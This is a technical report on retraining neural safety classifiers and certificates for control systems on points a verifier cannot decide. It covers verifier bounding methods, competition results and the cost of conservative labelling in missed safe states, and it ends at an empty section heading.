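# Retraining neural networks on points a verifier cannot decide, and what conservative retraining costs in missed safe states

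## Safe states, verifiers and the two kinds of error

An inverted pendulum on a cart is a standard test system in control engineering. A rod stands on a hinge, free to fall either way, and a controller pushes the cart left and right to keep the rod upright. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) also required the rod to stay within 45 degrees of the vertical. Whether it does depends on where it starts, and a neural network can learn to tell safe starting states from unsafe ones. Such networks make mistakes, some of which can be found by a verifier, a program that tries to prove things about a network. Engineers can then retrain the network on the points where the verifier could not produce a proof. If retraining makes the network reject more states, it will usually reject some safe ones too.

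A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For the pendulum there are two: the angle θ and the angular speed ω. A safe state is one from which the pendulum, under its stated controller and within a stated time (5 units in this set-up), never leans past the limit. Leaning less than 45 degrees right now is not enough. Take two states in which the rod is moving away from the vertical at speed 1.0. In this range the controller of Phan and colleagues reduces the motion to θ″ = −2θ′ − θ, and the lean peaks at

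(θ + ω) · exp(−ω / (θ + ω)).

From a lean of 0.5 radians (29 degrees), the rod peaks at 0.77 radians (44 degrees) and comes back. From 0.6 radians (34 degrees), it peaks at 0.86 radians (49 degrees). The second starting point is an unsafe state, although the rod starts well inside the limit.

Few systems have a formula like this one, so the label usually comes from an oracle, which is a simulator or a model checker (a program that works through the possible behaviours of a mathematical model). An oracle labels one state at a time. Phan and colleagues found that a trained network predicts the oracle's label in about a millisecond, which suits a monitor that has to classify states while the machine runs. The network's accepted region is the set of states it labels safe.

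Unlike the oracle, the verifier tries to prove a property of the network for every input in a region. For the pendulum, the property might be that the network accepts no state with an angle between 0.60 and 0.62 radians and a speed between 1.0 and 1.1, a box in which every state is unsafe. The verifier may prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or reach no decision. A counterexample is a specific state where evaluating the network confirms that the property fails. If the verifier reaches no decision, the region, or the single point, is undecided. A sound verifier never proves a false property, and a complete one always decides if it has enough time. In practice, time does run out. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) gives each run 150 minutes, and its algorithm has a separate case for an inconclusive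 verifier. An undecided region is not evidence of a mistake, because the network may be right about every state in it.

### Imitating the oracle, or proving a region safe

Phan and colleagues sampled 20,000 states, had the oracle label each one, and trained small classifiers (three layers of ten neurons in the main design) to reproduce the labels. Each network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which a threshold, 0.5 by default, turns into a verdict. They then tested the result on 10,000 fresh states. Such a test supports a statistical claim about states drawn in the same way, but it does not prove anything about the states in between. A network verifier cannot determine the true labels of those states on its own, because the classifier does not contain the pendulum's equations of motion. Someone has to give the verifier a region whose true label is already known, like the box above.

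A certificate is a network V whose proof includes the motion. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train V to approximate the worst value that a safety measure h takes along the path from a state. For the pendulum, h can be the size of the lean minus 45 degrees, so h(x) ≤ 0 means that state x respects the limit. The exact V for the two starting points above would be about −0.015 and +0.071 radians. The accepted region is the set where V(x) ≤ 0, so an approximation error of 0.02 radians is enough to exclude the safe starting point.

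Because of such errors, Yang and colleagues do not try to prove that V is exact. They prove two weaker conditions. With f(x) for the state one time step after x under the controller, these must hold for every x:

V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ h(x) ≤ 0  (constraint satisfaction)

V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(f(x)) ≤ 0  (forward invariance)

Constraint satisfaction means that no accepted state already breaks the limit. Forward invariance means that a system in the accepted region is still in it one step later. If both hold, a pendulum that starts in the region is still there after one step, therefore after two, and so on. It does not lean too far at any step, and this can be shown without simulating a long path.

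The verifier looks for a state with V(x) ≤ 0 and either h(x) > 0 or V(f(x)) > 0. Yang and colleagues write this search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the condition holds. Any solution it returns is nearly always a counterexample. The exception arises because the standard form of the program needs "≥ 0" in place of "> 0", so the solver can return a state exactly on the boundary, which does not violate the condition. This is one reason to evaluate every candidate before training on it.

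A state that breaks constraint satisfaction is over the limit but accepted, so accepting it is a mistake. A state that breaks forward invariance is accepted but has a rejected successor. Either the accepted state is unsafe, or it is safe and V is wrong about the successor. Yang and colleagues present the two conditions as necessary and sufficient for a region of safe states. The step-by-step argument above shows that they are sufficient. They are necessary for the set of all safe states, but not for every part of it. For example, a region that consists only of the state (0.5, 1.0) contains nothing unsafe, but it breaks forward invariance because the pendulum leaves it immediately. Retraining that removes a forward invariance counterexample by rejecting the accepted state may therefore reject a safe state.

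Classifiers and certificates can overlap. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) describes a certificate trained by classification. States in the safe region are labelled +1 and all others −1, and training is also constrained so that the network's value falls along every path from an accepted state.

### Counting the errors

A network that judges states can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is an unsafe state that the network declares safe. A missed safe state is a safe state that it declares unsafe. Here are invented counts for 10,000 sampled states of a system that is safe most of the time:

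| | Network accepts | Network rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 9,310 | 490 (missed safe states) | 9,800 |
| Truly unsafe | 20 (false acceptances) | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 9,330 | 670 | 10,000 |

False acceptances make up 20 / 10,000 = 0.2% of all states and 20 / 200 = 10% of the unsafe states. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the network look much safer. For missed safe states, the choice of denominator hardly matters here (490 / 10,000 = 4.9% against 490 / 9,800 = 5.0%) because nearly all the states are safe. It matters a great deal when safe states are rare. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 states were safe and the network missed 500 of them, the missed safe states would be 5% of all states and 50% of the safe ones.

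Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either figure. The network in the table classifies 94.9% of the states correctly. A network that accepted every state would classify 98% correctly, even though it would let through all 200 unsafe states.

Published error rates use different denominators. Phan and colleagues divide each kind of error by the size of the whole test set. Half the states in their balanced test sets are unsafe, so the share of unsafe states accepted is twice the printed number. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), on systems that issue warnings, counts needless warnings as a share of safe situations only. Clement and colleagues report the true feasible rate, which is the share of truly safe states that lie in the accepted region. They estimate it on 100,000 random states and count a state as truly safe if a 100-step simulation shows no violation.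 On their pendulum the rate is about 97%, so the certificate misses about 3% of the safe states.

The true feasible rate does not measure false acceptances, which is reasonable for a certificate because the proof covers them. But the proof does not account for missed safe states, so a network that rejects every state satisfies both conditions, since no accepted state exists to violate them. In practice, Yang and colleagues saw accepted regions shrink during retraining, in some cases until nothing was left.

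### "False negative" means opposite things

The two errors are usually called false positives and false negatives, but these names are confusing in this literature because authors disagree about which class is positive. Phan and colleagues call a state positive if it can reach the forbidden region, as a positive medical test means disease. Their false negative is therefore a false acceptance, which they call the most serious kind of error. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) uses "false positive" for the same error, a starting point that counts as safe but leads to a violation.

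Papers still disagree on what "false positive" and "false negative" mean. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, add a training penalty for false-positive safety predictions, by which they mean false acceptances. In the 2021 work on warning systems, a false positive is a needless warning, which corresponds to a missed safe state. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) use both conventions in a single paragraph of *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They call false negatives the dangerous error, explaining that an unsafe state classified as safe may lead to catastrophe, but then report that a search for this error found no false positives. Clement and colleagues give "false negative" a third meaning, a search that reports no violation although violations remain.

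Even the sign of V varies, with Yang and colleagues accepting a state when V ≤ 0 and Feng and colleagues when V > 0. Feng and colleagues also use a stronger definition of an unsafe state, in which the worst possible disturbance forces a failure whatever the controller does. Yang and colleagues consider only what happens under one fixed controller. A state can therefore be safe under one paper's definition and unsafe under another's without either network being wrong. The rest of this report uses the terms false acceptance and missed safe state for the two errors, whatever a given paper calls them.

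### Why the errors are not interchangeable

Nesti and colleagues built a Furuta pendulum, which stands on the end of a rotating arm, that shows the consequences of each kind of error. Its state x consists of two angles and two speeds. A neural network normally controls the pendulum, and a safety monitor checks every two milliseconds whether x is still in a region from which a simpler, trusted controller can recover. That region is the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1, where P is a fixed matrix. When x leaves the region, the monitor switches control to the trusted controller.

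If the monitor accepts an unrecoverable state, the neural controller stays in charge too long, and the trusted controller can no longer save the pendulum when it takes over. In a laboratory the rod just falls over, but on a vehicle the same mistake can cause a collision. If the monitor instead rejects a recoverable state, the trusted controller takes over unnecessarily and keeps control until xᵀPx drops below 0.1, a rule that Nesti and colleagues added to stop the two controllers from alternating too often. One missed safe state therefore reduces performance for more than a moment. In other systems, missing safe states may cause needless stops or corrections, or prevent the machine from using a range of speeds and angles it could handle.

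*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* compares the inconvenience of a false alarm with the catastrophe of a missed danger, and most of this literature ranks the errors the same way. The paper also notes that a system that always warns never misses a danger but is useless. How much harm a missed safe state does depends on what happens after it is rejected. Clement and colleagues used a certificate to check a small racing car's planned steering, with a backup controller that took over whenever the planned action would leave the accepted region. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, this filter intervened at a mean rate of 58.2% and the car never crashed. The planned steering alone crashed in all five runs and the backup controller alone crashed in four, so handing over control did not by itself guarantee safety. The intervention rate does not separate the corrections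 that prevented a crash from those that a larger accepted region would have made unnecessary.

### The retraining procedure

Retraining starts from a network already trained on labelled states or the equations of motion. A falsifier searches for states where the network may fail, but it cannot prove that there are no counterexamples. Evaluation or the oracle confirms which failures are real, and the network trains on the confirmed states along with its existing data. Once the falsifier finds nothing more, the verifier runs. A proof ends the loop, and a counterexample goes back into training. If the verifier cannot decide a point or region, someone has to choose whether to split it, label it and train on it, or treat it as unsafe. The last step is to measure both errors on fresh states.

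## Finding the points the verifier cannot decide

Finding the exact range of a network's output over a region takes a lot of computation, so most verifiers instead compute a certified bound that the output provably never exceeds in that region. A low enough bound proves the property being checked, but a bound that is too high may mean that the output really goes that high or only that the calculation was crude.

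A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show this. Each neuron applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), and the output is

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 1.2

Suppose the verifier has to prove that f(x) ≤ 0 for every x between −1 and 1. This is easy to prove by hand. When x < 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so f(x) = x − 0.2. When x ≥ 0, f(x) = (x + 1) − x − 1.2 = −0.2. The true maximum is therefore −0.2, so the property holds.

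### Interval bounds and branch and bound

The simplest certified bounds come from pushing the range of the input through the network one operation at a time:

1. x lies in [−1, 1], so x + 1 lies in [0, 2], and so does ReLU(x + 1).
2. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
3. The difference is therefore at most 2 − 0 = 2, and f(x) is at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8.

The bound of 0.8 is correct but too loose to prove anything. Reaching it would require x to be 1 in the first neuron and 0 or less in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not account for both neurons receiving the same x.

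Branch and bound reduces the damage by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. After a split at 0, the left half is easy: ReLU(x + 1) is at most 1 and ReLU(x) is 0, so the bound is −0.2. On the right half the bound is still 0.8. In general, for a box from a to a + w on the right half, the first neuron outputs at most a + w + 1 and the second at least a, which gives an upper bound of w − 0.2. Only the width matters:

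| Box width w | Boxes on the right half | Upper bound on f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | no proof |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | no proof |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.05 | no proof |
| 0.125 | 8 | −0.075 | proof |

Verifiers that split the input usually have a minimum box size, because otherwise they might split forever. If the minimum here is 0.25, the verifier stops with four undecided boxes that cover half the input range. The property holds in all four, and halving each box once more would have proved it.

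If the constant is 0.9 instead of 1.2, f(x) is 0.1 everywhere on the right half. The bound for a box of width 0.25 is then 0.35, so the same four boxes stay undecided, but every point in them is a failure. The box from −0.25 to 0 now stays undecided too, with a bound of 0.1, and only its points above −0.1 are failures. An undecided region may therefore contain real failures or none, and finding out which takes further work. If the constant is 1.0, the true maximum is exactly 0 and the property holds, but the interval bound is w, so no minimum width is small enough to prove it.

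Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, use branch and bound on a barrier function, a certificate that accepts a state when h(x) ≥ 0. (In this part of the literature, h is the network itself, not the safety measure of the previous section.) Their boxes start with a half-width of 0.2, and splitting stops once the half-width is at most 0.005, which takes six halvings. If each split halves every side, one starting box can become 4⁶ = 4,096 boxes for their two-dimensional pendulum and 16⁶, about 17 million, for their four-dimensional navigation task. The extra computation needed for a smaller minimum size therefore rises quickly with the number of dimensions.

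The verifier of Wang and colleagues has a further source of looseness. Their system moves in continuous time, so forward invariance becomes a condition on how fast h changes. For some allowed control input,

∇h(x) · ẋ + γ h(x) ≥ 0

where ẋ is the velocity of the state, ∇h is the gradient of h and γ is a positive constant. Wang and colleagues bound ∇h, ẋ and h separately over the box and then combine the worst values, as if each could occur at a different state. The two-neuron example goes wrong in the same way. They point out that their method is sound but not complete, so a missing proof does not refute the certificate. Their training loop nevertheless treats every box left at the minimum size as a violation.

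They also train the network to satisfy its conditions with a margin of 0.05, which makes the proof easier. They note that the margin shrinks the accepted region. The smaller region can leave out some safe states.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. It encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input and carries these through the network in place of plain ranges. On [−1, 1] the value x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. ReLU(x) has a bend at 0, but any line αx with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below it. Since f subtracts this neuron, a line below the neuron gives an upper bound on f:

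f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − αx − 1.2 = (1 − α)x − 0.2

With α = 0 the bound is 0.8, no better than before, but with α = 1 it is −0.2, which is the true maximum and completes the proof without any splitting. A good choice of slope can avoid a lot of splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to tighten its linear bounds, then branches where they are still too loose. It won the field's annual competition in 2025, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). According to that report, the best tools now seem to be converging on this combination of bound tightening and branching, run on graphics processors.

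Linear bounds are not always exact because a straight line cannot match a function that bends. In a deep network, the gaps accumulate from layer to layer.

### Splitting on neurons and running out of time

A verifier can also split on each ReLU neuron's phase, which is active if the neuron's input is at least 0 and inactive otherwise. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the network is linear. In the example, only ReLU(x) changes phase between −1 and 1, which leaves two cases, x − 0.2 and −0.2. Both are easy to check without any minimum width.

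In a larger network the verifier builds a search tree. At each node it computes bounds under the phases chosen so far. If the bounds rule out a failure, it abandons that branch. If it finds a concrete failure, the search ends. Otherwise it picks another neuron and tries both phases. The number of phase combinations is finite, so the search always finishes in principle, but 50 neurons with open phases allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Users therefore set a time limit. If it expires before the search ends, the unexplored part of the tree may contain a failure.

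### Solvers with a tolerance

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers search for numbers that make a logical formula true. To check a network, one writes a formula that describes a failure, such as "−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and f(x) > 0". If the solver shows the formula is unsatisfiable, the network has no such failure.

The suitable solver depends on the equations of motion. If they are polynomial, Z3 can decide the question exactly. If they contain sines or exponentials, a common choice is dReal, which works with a user-set tolerance δ. It returns either "unsatisfiable", which is a proof, or "δ-satisfiable", which means only that the formula has a solution when its constraints are loosened by δ. In the two-neuron example with δ = 0.25, the loosened condition is f(x) > −0.25. Every x from 0 to 1 meets it, so dReal could return "δ-satisfiable" although the property holds. With δ = 0.001, it would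 have to return "unsatisfiable". If the true maximum is exactly 0, no positive δ removes the ambiguity. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2026), Ren, Xue and colleagues therefore count a δ-satisfiable result as inconclusive.

SMT solvers can also be slow. Wang and colleagues tried both methods on a pendulum certificate, a network with a single layer of 36 neurons. With an SMT solver, training reached its limit of 100 rounds after 5,312 seconds without a proof. With branch and bound, it produced a proof after 1,214 seconds. They also report 0.004 seconds per counterexample for branch and bound, against 1.34 for the SMT solver. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the branch-and-bound "counterexamples" are centres of undecided boxes, and some of them may not be failures.

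### Sorting real failures from loose bounds

It makes sense to try the quickest checks first. The quickest is to evaluate the network at one candidate state, either the one the solver returned or the centre of the box. In the version of the example with the constant 0.9, the point x = 0.125 gives 0.1, which confirms a failure. With 1.2, the same point gives −0.2, which rules out a failure there but not in the rest of the box. Checking forward invariance for a certificate takes two evaluations, one at the state and one at its successor.

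Evaluation can be ambiguous when the violation is tiny. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They scored the competition twice, once requiring an actual violation on the evaluation machine and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. Rounding can even make an increasing function decrease in places. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic but in 32-bit arithmetic is slightly lower at 15.00000286 than at 15. A very small violation is worth confirming on the hardware that will run the network.

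If the candidate is harmless, the next check is an attack on the whole box. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point and takes repeated steps towards a violation. If a step leaves the box, the method moves the point back to the nearest point inside. An attack that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the box contains no violation. One set of 50 competition problems contains hidden counterexamples that are meant to be hard for this kind of search. The tool α,β-CROWN found all 50, NeuralSAT found 30 and CORA found none.

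Another competition set contains 200 image-classifier problems, all chosen because an attack with 1,000 restarts found no failure and simple linear bounds gave no proof. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of them and left 75 with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The verifier can split the boxes that survive an attack again and reuse some of its earlier work. If a combination of neuron phases is impossible in a region, it is impossible in every part of that region. Elsaleh and colleagues store these combinations and reuse them when the verifier checks a smaller part of the region. This made their verifier up to 1.9 times faster on three kinds of task, including input splitting.

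An exact solver runs last because it takes the most computation. By then the boxes are small, so fewer neurons usually change phase inside them. In the example, no neuron changes phase on the right half, so the solver has only one linear case to check in each box left undecided at width 0.25. If the solver runs out of time, the box stays undecided.

### Exact verification of ReLU barrier functions

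Exact methods for barrier functions rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. The neurons divide the state space into linear regions, and in each one the output is w · x + c, with w and c constant. At the edge of the accepted region, where the output is 0, the state must not move outwards. At the points of this edge inside a given linear region, this means w · v(x) ≥ 0, where v(x) is the velocity of the state.

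The difficulty arises at the kinks, where linear regions meet and the output has no single slope. Some methods assume a slope there and enclose all its possible values. Others check a sufficient condition, which guarantees safety if it holds but leaves safety undecided if it fails. Ren and colleagues argue that both approaches reject valid certificates.

Their own condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Under mild assumptions about the shape of the boundary, the accepted region is forward invariant exactly when w · v(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point of each linear region that the boundary crosses or runs along. The kinks need no separate treatment. An exact method from 2023 must check every combination of linear regions that meet at a point. Where ten regions meet, that means 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, while the new condition needs at most ten checks.

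Ren and colleagues assume that the boundary is connected. Their algorithm finds one linear region on it, then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the whole boundary. In each region, an optimiser searches for a point where w · v(x) is negative, which would refute the certificate. If the optimiser finds none and the system is nonlinear, dReal tries to prove that none exists. This check could still be inconclusive, but it never was in their experiments.

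In tests on 24 certificates for four systems with two to six dimensions, the proposed method proved 17 and refuted 7. The 2023 method proved 5, returned "unknown" on 13 and crashed on the other 6. Nine of those 13 unknown certificates were valid, so treating "unknown" as "wrong" would have misjudged most of them.

Even with these gains, exact verification can take hours. The smallest two-dimensional certificate took about 4 seconds to verify, but a six-dimensional one with two layers of 12 neurons took 31,113 seconds (over eight and a half hours). On the same six-dimensional system, a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons took under six minutes.

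Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, reduce computation differently, for systems where a controller can choose among several inputs. They first try simple sufficient conditions on each boundary region, such as whether the system stays inside with no control input, and call an exact solver only where these fail. Checking a certificate with two layers of 512 neurons for a two-dimensional system took 3.3 seconds, compared with 631 seconds for the 2023 method and more than three hours for both dReal and Z3. On an eight-dimensional system, SEEV needed at most 22.4 seconds, while all three alternatives exceeded three hours. Ren and colleagues do not compare their method with SEEV, and the systems differ, so these run times do not show which method is faster.

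SEEV's running time depends heavily on the number of linear regions along the boundary. The network with two layers of 512 neurons had only 15, while another with a single layer of 128 neurons had 5,778 and took 20.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that encourages a simpler boundary. For a spacecraft certificate, the strongest penalty reduced the count from 6,371 to 627 and left coverage of the safe region unchanged at 98.6%. For one obstacle-avoidance certificate, it reduced the count from 40 to 13, but coverage fell from 91.9% to about 86%, so the certificate missed more safe states. SEEV works only for ReLU networks, and Zhang and colleagues describe exact verification of other barrier networks as an open problem.

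### How often verifiers return no verdict

The 2025 competition gives some idea of how common undecided results are. Every problem had a time limit, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scored zero. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. The 124 it left open all came from image classification, where networks can have thousands of inputs and millions of parameters. On one image classification set, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem, it decided only 64.5%. Other tools did worse overall, and NNV solved 41% of the main track. These rates depend on which problems the organisers and contributors chose, and several sets deliberately leave out easy ones.

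One set is much closer to the networks in this report. Yang and colleagues contributed neural safety certificates for control systems with two to six dimensions, each with a few thousand parameters at most. Six of the 12 problems had a valid certificate and six had a counterexample:

| Tool | Proofs (of 6) | Counterexamples (of 6) | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 0 (one wrong verdict) |
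| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The best tool decided all twelve problems, so for certificates of this size an undecided result may only mean that a stronger verifier is needed. The other tools had more trouble with proofs than with counterexamples, and 18 of their 21 missing verdicts were on valid certificates. Twelve problems are a small sample, but the 13 unknown certificates of Ren and colleagues show the same pattern. Retraining on every undecided result as if it were a failure would often push the network away from correct decisions.

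Verifiers reach a verdict much less often when they have to check the program that runs the network, including its rounding errors. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of them and a wrong one on 3%, leaving about 86% with no verdict.

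## Choosing which points to add and how to label them

"Undecided" can refer to two problems. The oracle may be unable to determine whether a state is safe, so the right label is unknown and the training data has a gap. Or the right label may be known, but the verifier cannot prove that the network gives it everywhere in a region, which is no reason to change any labels.

Suppose a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 radians has to label the pendulum state with a lean of 0.52 radians and a speed of 1.0. The rod peaks at 0.787 radians, slightly over the limit of 0.785, so the state is unsafe. But when the solver checks whether the rod reaches the limit, it accepts any peak above 0.775, and when it checks whether the rod stays below the limit, it accepts any peak under 0.795. It can therefore return "δ-satisfiable" for both checks. Neither result is a proof, so the label is unknown.

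Every state is unsafe in the box with leans from 0.60 to 0.62 radians and speeds from 1.0 to 1.1. The verifier may fail to prove that the network rejects the whole box, but any state from it can still go into the training set correctly labeled as unsafe. If a box crosses the true boundary, the oracle has to label its points one by one.

When a verifier cannot decide whether a certificate network meets conditions such as forward invariance in a box, the result gives no information about whether the states there are safe. Marking the whole box unsafe would therefore be a guess.

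### When the oracle cannot decide

Phan and colleagues use the solver to try to prove first that a state is safe, then that it is unsafe. They planned to label a state unsafe if both checks failed, but this never happened in their experiments. Undecided states lie in a thin band around the true boundary, where random samples seldom fall. A falsifier is more likely to find states in this band, because a well-trained network makes most of its mistakes there. For deterministic systems, Phan and colleagues could also use a simulator, which always returns a verdict, although numerical error can make it wrong near the boundary.

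Suppose the verifier leaves 40 states undecided, 10 of them are unsafe, and the network currently accepts all 40. Labelling them all unsafe is right for 10 and wrong for 30. If the network fits these labels, it makes no false acceptances among the 40 but misses 30 safe states, and probably some of their safe neighbours too. The labelling is worthwhile if one false acceptance does more harm than three missed safe states, which seems likely on a vehicle. If only one of the 40 were unsafe, a false acceptance would have to be more than 39 times as harmful as a missed safe state.

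Refining the oracle can settle some of the labels. At a tolerance of 0.001, the solver can prove that the pendulum state above is unsafe, because its peak of 0.7873 is higher than the loosened limit of 0.7864. Suppose that refinement settles 36 of the 40 states and leaves four undecided, of which one is unsafe and three are safe. Labelling those four unsafe then produces three wrong labels instead of 30. Refinement takes more computing time, but if there is only time to check a few states this way, choosing them at random still gives a rough estimate of how many of the others are unsafe.

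Dropping the 40 states avoids wrong labels but gives the network no new information. Its classifications of those states then depend on the labelled states nearby, and all 10 false acceptances may remain. If the engineers also drop undecided states from the test set, the measured error rates will not include these mistakes.

A soft label is a number between the values for the two classes, such as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Each of the 40 states could get 0.25, the true share of unsafe ones. A network that fits this label outputs about 0.25 for all 40. At the usual threshold of 0.5 it accepts them all, including the 10 unsafe states, and at a threshold of 0.2 it rejects them all, including the 30 safe ones. The soft label does not help the network tell the two groups apart, so which error it makes still depends on the threshold.

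Giving the unsafe label a lower weight matters only if nearby training states are labelled safe. Suppose 30 confirmed safe states lie among the 40 states labelled unsafe, and the network gives nearly the same output for all 70. Under the common loss functions (squared error and cross-entropy), the best single output is the weighted average of the labels. At full weight, this is 40 / (40 + 30) = 0.57, so the network rejects all 70 states, including the 30 safe ones. At a weight of 0.25, it is 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, so the network accepts all 70. Without the 30 safe states, the average would be 1 at any weight above zero.

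Of the four choices, only refining the oracle can reduce both errors, so it makes sense to try it first. Phan and colleagues never had to use their rule, so this conclusion comes from the arithmetic rather than from results.

### Picking points from an unproved region

Retraining on an unproved region requires choosing which of its points to use. In the two-neuron example with the constant 0.9, all the failures in the undecided box from −0.25 to 0 lie above −0.1, in the top 40% of the box.

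At the centre of the box, x = −0.125, the output is −0.025, so the centre is not a violation, even though the box contains many. An attack that follows the slope upwards ends at x = 0, where the output is 0.1, the largest violation in the box. Ten random samples would contain about four violations, with a 0.6% chance of containing none. Sampling works less well when violations are rare. If they fill only 0.1% of a box, 1,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing them all.

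With the constant 1.2, even the worst point in the box is harmless. Adding more points from such a box may not help much, because the network already handles them correctly. The options then are to split the box further or to train on the certified bound over the whole box, a method that *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes.

Searching a small undecided box is easier than searching the whole state space. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) uses this during verification. Its verifier marks each part of the domain as verified or unknown, and the algorithm then searches some of these parts, usually the one with the worst bound, for counterexamples that training missed. If it finds any, it shrinks the region it is trying to verify until the region excludes them all. This avoids retraining on the counterexamples,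 but the smaller region can also leave out states where the condition holds.

### Are false counterexamples harmful?

Researchers disagree about whether to add false counterexamples, which are points the solver reports as violations but which do not violate the certificate's conditions. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, accept such points from the solver dReal. They argue that a later proof is still sound and that the extra points make the next certificate more robust, though they sometimes require more training rounds. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, list it as an advantage of their exact verifier that no false counterexamples corrupt the training set. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, point out that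 dReal may keep returning false counterexamples to a valid certificate, so the retraining loop may never end.

Much depends on how the point enters training. If training evaluates the certificate's true condition at the point, a harmless point gets only a small penalty or none. Yarbrough and colleagues use the penalty

log(1 + exp(8v)) / 8

where v is the amount by which the point violates the condition. A violation of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.146, while a point that meets the condition with 0.1 to spare still gives 0.046. The harmless point therefore pushes the network towards a wider margin, but it does not teach it anything false.

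The risk is greater if training applies a stricter condition than necessary or makes the network reject the point. Peruffo and colleagues require their barrier function B not to increase where B(x) = 0. This is hard for the solver to check, so after a timeout they search the wider band |B(x)| < 0.05. A point in this band may fail the check even though the real condition does not apply to it. If training then makes the network reject such a point when it is safe, the result is a missed safe state.

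### Adding points around a confirmed counterexample

Retraining on one confirmed counterexample often improves the network little. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example with a Lyapunov function, a certificate that a system settles at a resting point. Retraining fixes the network at the first counterexample, but the verifier then finds a different one, and only the third network passes. A single point also has little influence on the training loss, since its weight in an average over 1,000 samples is one thousandth.

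Peruffo and colleagues add random points around each counterexample. The network's output changes continuously, so nearby points are likely to fail too. They then follow the gradient from these points towards larger violations, which takes very little computation. Fossil, a tool for synthesising certificates, adds the same two kinds of points. Excluding the counterexample and running the solver again would also produce more points, but this is slow, and the next solution may be almost identical because only a single point is excluded.

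In the two-neuron example, suppose the solver returns x = −0.05, where the violation is 0.05. Following the gradient to x = 0 doubles the violation to 0.1. A cloud of points from x = −0.15 to 0.05 contains real violations in 75% of its width, and the rest is harmless.

Yarbrough and colleagues also look for the worst violations, but they start from a separate counterexample in each part of the state space that fails. For one pendulum certificate this gave 15 counterexamples in a single round. For the requirement that the certificate's value falls, they start from the first counterexample the search finds and use local optimisation to move it to the worst violation nearby. They also add fresh samples from the whole domain in every round.

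Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, sample points near each counterexample that the verifier Marabou finds, so that retraining changes the network's behaviour smoothly in the neighbourhood instead of overfitting to one point. For the same reason, they retrain with a learning rate 50 times lower than in the first round of training.

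They also fix the certificate's value on states that a simple rule can identify as already in the unsafe region or at the goal, and they train the network only on the rest.

### Labelling the extra points

Points added to train a certificate need no labels, because its conditions can be evaluated at every point in the cloud. A classifier needs a label for each point, and copying the counterexample's label to its neighbours is risky. Suppose the network wrongly accepts the pendulum state with a lean of 0.53 radians and a speed of 1.0. At this speed, the true boundary between safe and unsafe states is at about 0.518 radians. If the cloud covers leans from 0.48 to 0.58, about 38% of its points are safe. Labelling the whole cloud unsafe would train the network to reject these safe points, so the oracle should label each point separately.

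The oracle can also help with forward invariance counterexamples. Retraining can remove one by making the network reject the first state or accept the successor. If a simulation shows that the first state is safe for the whole time horizon, accepting the successor is usually the better repair. For example, the pendulum state (0.5, 1.0) is safe, so the states the pendulum passes through as it returns are safe too. If the first state is unsafe, the network should reject it.

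### How much the extra points help

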